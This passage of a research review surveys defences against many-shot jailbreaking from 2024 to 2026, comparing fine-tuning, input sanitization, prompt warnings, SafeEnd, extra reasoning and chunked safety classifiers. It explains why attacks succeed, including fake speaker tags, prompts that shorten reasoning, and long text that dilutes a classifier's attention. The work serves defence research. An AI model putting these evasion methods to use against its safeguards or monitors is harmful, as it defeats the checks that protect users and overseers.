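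Both averages are power laws with an exponent of 1, and lowering the prior changes only C. With the lower prior, reaching a given NLL takes a fixed number of extra shots for any one question, but 5.6 times as many shots for the average. A different spread of r would give a different exponent. Simple Bayesian learning plus averaging can therefore raise the intercept and leave the exponent unchanged, even if no single question follows a power law. Plotting the curves for individual questions before and after training would show whether this happened in 2024.

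## Attempts to flatten the slope, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, three months after Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, Meta reported a fix. It had added examples to Llama 3.1's fine-tuning data in which an assistant behaves safely after a prompt full of unsafe demonstrations. Meta wrote that this neutralized attacks of up to 256 shots, with little or no effect on most measures of helpfulness or on how often the model refused harmless requests.

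Meta tested resistance to many-shot jailbreaking with invented chat histories of unsafe requests and unsafe answers, each followed by an unrelated final request. Its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, broke Meta's safety policies less often than two unnamed competing models. Meta had no matching set of harmless prompts, so it did not measure false refusals on this test. The benchmark is internal, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

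Meta did not report a slope, so its result does not contradict the 2024 finding. A higher intercept alone could have raised the number of shots needed for the attack to succeed above 256, the most Meta tested.

### A flatter slope in Llama 3.1 8B

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who was also an author of the 2024 study, directly challenged its finding in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the smallest model in Meta's release, and found that the slope became much flatter and often disappeared.

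The training set had about 4,000 examples of three kinds: many-shot attacks, ordinary conversations, and a harmless number-sequence task that the model had to learn from its prompt. Each attack ended with the assistant refusing the harmful question or answering without an insult, and the model trained only on that last response.

They also studied input sanitization, which strips user text of the special tags that mark who is speaking. An attacker then has to fake a conversation with invented labels. Half of the training attacks used the real tags and half used invented ones.

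Ackerman and Panickssery took 100 questions from each of four datasets, three of harmful requests and one of insults. They raised the number of shots from 0 to 48 in steps of two, keeping the earlier examples each time, and fitted a line to the average NLL. Sanitization alone made the slope significantly flatter. Fine-tuning flattened it further, and the combination also raised the NLL itself.

They then had the models write answers to the longest attacks, which had 48 shots, or 28 for one dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

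| Dataset | Original model | Fine-tuned | Original, sanitized input | Fine-tuned, sanitized input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 56 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests 3 | 79 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 100 | 27 | 99 |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, came within three percentage points of these figures everywhere except on insults from the original model with sanitized input, where it approved 46%. These results supply success rates, which the 2024 work on targeted training did not report alongside its NLLs. The samples are still fairly small, so even a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

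Ackerman and Panickssery tried using activation steering to make the model recognize that the attack text came from the user and not from itself. Weak steering had no effect on the attack, and strong steering also disrupted the model's normal use of its prompt. Training the model to interpret the added vectors did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

The researchers also tried training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful answers as well as the real assistant's good one, on the theory that this would sharpen the distinction between the two speakers. This variant was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, but they abandoned it because they considered it too dangerous: the model might also be learning to misbehave.

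### Effects on ordinary use

A model could resist the attack by ignoring examples in its prompt, which would make it less useful. To check for this, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model up to 64 examples of strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the rule about as well as the original, which is encouraging. However, the training data had included another task with number sequences, so the test resembled the training. A test on translation or classification would be better evidence about in-context learning in general.

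The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and it still refused the harmful ones. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original model scored 7.85, a difference well within the range expected from chance.

In side-by-side comparisons on long, ordinary conversations, however, the two judges preferred the original model's answers 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style it had learned in earlier training. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set of normal conversations would reduce this effect.

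### Why the results differ

The two studies trained and tested on different ranges of shots:

| | 2024 targeted training | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Shots in training attacks | Up to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Shots in tests | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Longest test compared with longest training attack | Three times as long | Shorter |
| Slope for harmful answers | About the same | Flatter, often flat |

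Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to including attacks with invented speaker tags in the training data. They write that without these attacks, the fine-tuned model does not generalize beyond its training set. Varied tags may well stop a model from learning to recognize only one format.

The difference in range is at least as plausible an explanation. The 2024 tests measured whether training on short attacks protects a model against longer ones. The 2025 tests used only attack lengths within the range the model had trained on, so it could have learned to respond well at each of those lengths without becoming more resistant to an attack of several hundred shots. Training one model on short attacks and another on long ones, with the same tags, would distinguish between the two explanations.

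The amount of training is a less likely reason. Even if each of the 4,000 examples had been 8,192 tokens long, the total would be about 33 million tokens, compared with about a billion in the 2024 supervised experiment.

The studies also disagree about sanitization. In 2024, changing the speaker labels moved the intercept but barely changed the exponent. In Ackerman and Panickssery's study, sanitization flattened the slope, but they suspect that their small model resisted attacks with unfamiliar labels partly because it could not make sense of them. If so, the flatter slope partly reflects the model's limited ability, and sanitization would protect a larger model less.

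Their projection suggests that fine-tuning may have only delayed the attack on at least one dataset. They estimated that inappropriate answers to the first set of harmful requests begin at an NLL of about 1.0. This is presumably an average per token, since the 2024 totals for whole answers ran into the hundreds. At its new slope, the fine-tuned model would reach that value at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

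Ackerman and Panickssery found this reassuring because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, a quarter of what the attack would need. But that was the limit of the earlier Llama 3. Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000 tokens, enough for about 1,000 shots, so a 256-shot attack would fit easily. The projection extends a line more than five times past its last measured point, and the curve might level off before then. Testing the fine-tuned model at 256 shots would be simple and much more informative than the projection.

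### Meta's claim and the original model

The "original model" in these tests was the version Meta released after its own safety training. Meta wrote that it had fine-tuned its models against many-shot attacks, but the 8B model still gave inappropriate answers to 44% of one set of harmful requests at 48 shots. Arora and colleagues had also found that the attack worked on this model.

Several differences could explain the gap. Meta's published comparison used the 405B model, and Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe. The attack formats also differed, with Ackerman and Panickssery placing a fake conversation inside one user message and Meta building a chat history. The insults result is harder to compare with Meta's claim because insulting the user might not break a safety policy.

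The 8B model clearly remained vulnerable on the harmful requests, which are closer to what Meta tested. Meta's claim of neutralization therefore does not hold for every model in the family and every form of the attack.

### Defences added to the prompt

Some developers have changed the model's input instead of its weights. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences in 2024 against attacks of 205 shots, which succeeded 61% of the time with no defence. The first, proposed by Wei and colleagues, puts examples of the assistant refusing harmful questions before the user's prompt. It lowered the success rate only to 54%. The second puts warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt and lowered the rate to 2%.

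The Bayesian account would predict the weak result for refusals. If a refusal carries about as much evidence as a harmful shot, a few refusals can do little against 205 harmful shots. A warning is an instruction rather than another example, so it does not have to match the harmful shots in number. But a 2% success rate at one length is not enough to determine the slope, and an attacker who knew about the warning could write examples in which the assistant ignores it.

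Instructions can also become less effective as a prompt grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested defences against four other jailbreaks after padding the prompt with extra text. With short prompts, a protective system prompt (instructions the developer places before the conversation) did about as well as the alternatives. With longer padding, the model resisted the jailbreaks less well with the protective prompt than without it.

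Steering towards refusal and the paper's own adapters, which are small additions to the model, held up better. Both act on the model's internal activity at every token. The attacks were not many-shot attacks, so the result is not direct evidence about the exponent. It does suggest that a warning should be tested at the full length of the context window, and that one placed only at the start may not be enough.

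*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, a defence that adds one fixed example of a harmful question and a refusal after the user's final question. The paper reports that SafeEnd greatly reduced the success of four kinds of long-prompt attack on models including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while preserving their general abilities.

One refusal at the end thus seems to achieve what several at the start did not. Position is a likely reason, since Dai and Patel found that late examples have extra influence.

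The paper's own explanation extends its account of the attack as a form of fine-tuning, treating the refusal as a strong step back. In support, it shows that as the number of shots grew from 1 to 16, the internal representation of a fixed harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that typical of harmless ones.

The mathematics is less convincing. The theory is meant to explain why the shift keeps growing with the number of shots, but its formula averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them up, so with a fixed step size the shift would not keep growing. The formula also has the added refusal changing the representation of the question before it. In models of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so text added after a question can change the answer but not the representation of the question. SafeEnd may work well, but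 probably not quite in the way the theory describes.

### More reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more of these steps without retraining them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra reasoning protects two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, against attacks that neither had been specially trained to resist.

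In their main many-shot test, the researchers had models solve mathematics problems while ignoring a marked part of the prompt, which they filled with examples of wrong answers. Depending on the test, the goal was to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

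More reasoning did not always make the attack less successful. When the target was seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think that at very low levels the model could not do enough computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

In these results, enough reasoning defeats an attack of a given length, whereas in the 2024 results a long enough attack was expected to overcome a given amount of training. Neither result shows what happens when the attacker and the defender both keep scaling up, and the OpenAI researchers did not fit a power law that would help answer this.

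Extra reasoning was less clearly useful against harmful requests. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on a standard set of these requests, but up to 25% of the time when the researchers reworded them in the past tense, and more reasoning did not seem to reduce the higher rate. The researchers inspected the answers and concluded that many of these cases were ambiguous. For example, general information about a crime may or may not break a policy. More reasoning can help a model solve an arithmetic problem, but it cannot settle whether an answer is allowed when the policy is unclear.

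An attacker can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. The researchers combined a 64-shot attack with a prompt meant to make the model think less, and found o1-mini much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. They note that a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

### Classifiers that read the prompt

A developer can also use a safety classifier, a separate model that checks prompts and blocks harmful ones. This could stop an attack regardless of the main model's exponent, provided the classifier still works on long prompts.

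*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifier setups on harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful inputs the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Their accuracy on harmless inputs hardly changed.

The share caught fell mainly because the classifiers' attention to the harmful passage shrank as the harmless text around it grew. When the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when harmless text surrounded the passage.

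Six classifiers caught an average of 93% of many-shot attacks at the shortest length tested, but only 39% at 16 times that length, even though dilution should matter less when an attack contains harmful text from beginning to end. A classifier built on a language model can itself learn from the shots. One caught only 11% of the attacks overall, mostly because the examples had distracted it from its task, and it returned no valid verdict in 88% of cases.

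Chen and colleagues divided each long prompt into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checked each piece separately and blocked the prompt if any piece looked harmful. All six classifiers then caught every many-shot attack in the test. Length no longer helps the attacker, because each check covers only a few shots and every added shot is another chance of detection.

Checking a prompt in pieces risks false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless 512-word pieces, independently of one another, it would block nearly half of all harmless 32,768-word prompts. The many-shot test had no harmless prompts, so its perfect score does not account for false alarms. The main test did include harmless prompts, and a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms improved there from 65 to 82 out of 100, although the researchers had used similar data to choose the piece size for each prompt length.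 Checking the pieces also takes more computing power than checking the whole prompt once.

The method works best when the shots are recognizably harmful. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that attack success does not always rise with the number of harmful shots, and that harmless examples or even meaningless filler can weaken a model's safety. In a prompt filled with such text, the final request may be the only harmful part a classifier can detect.
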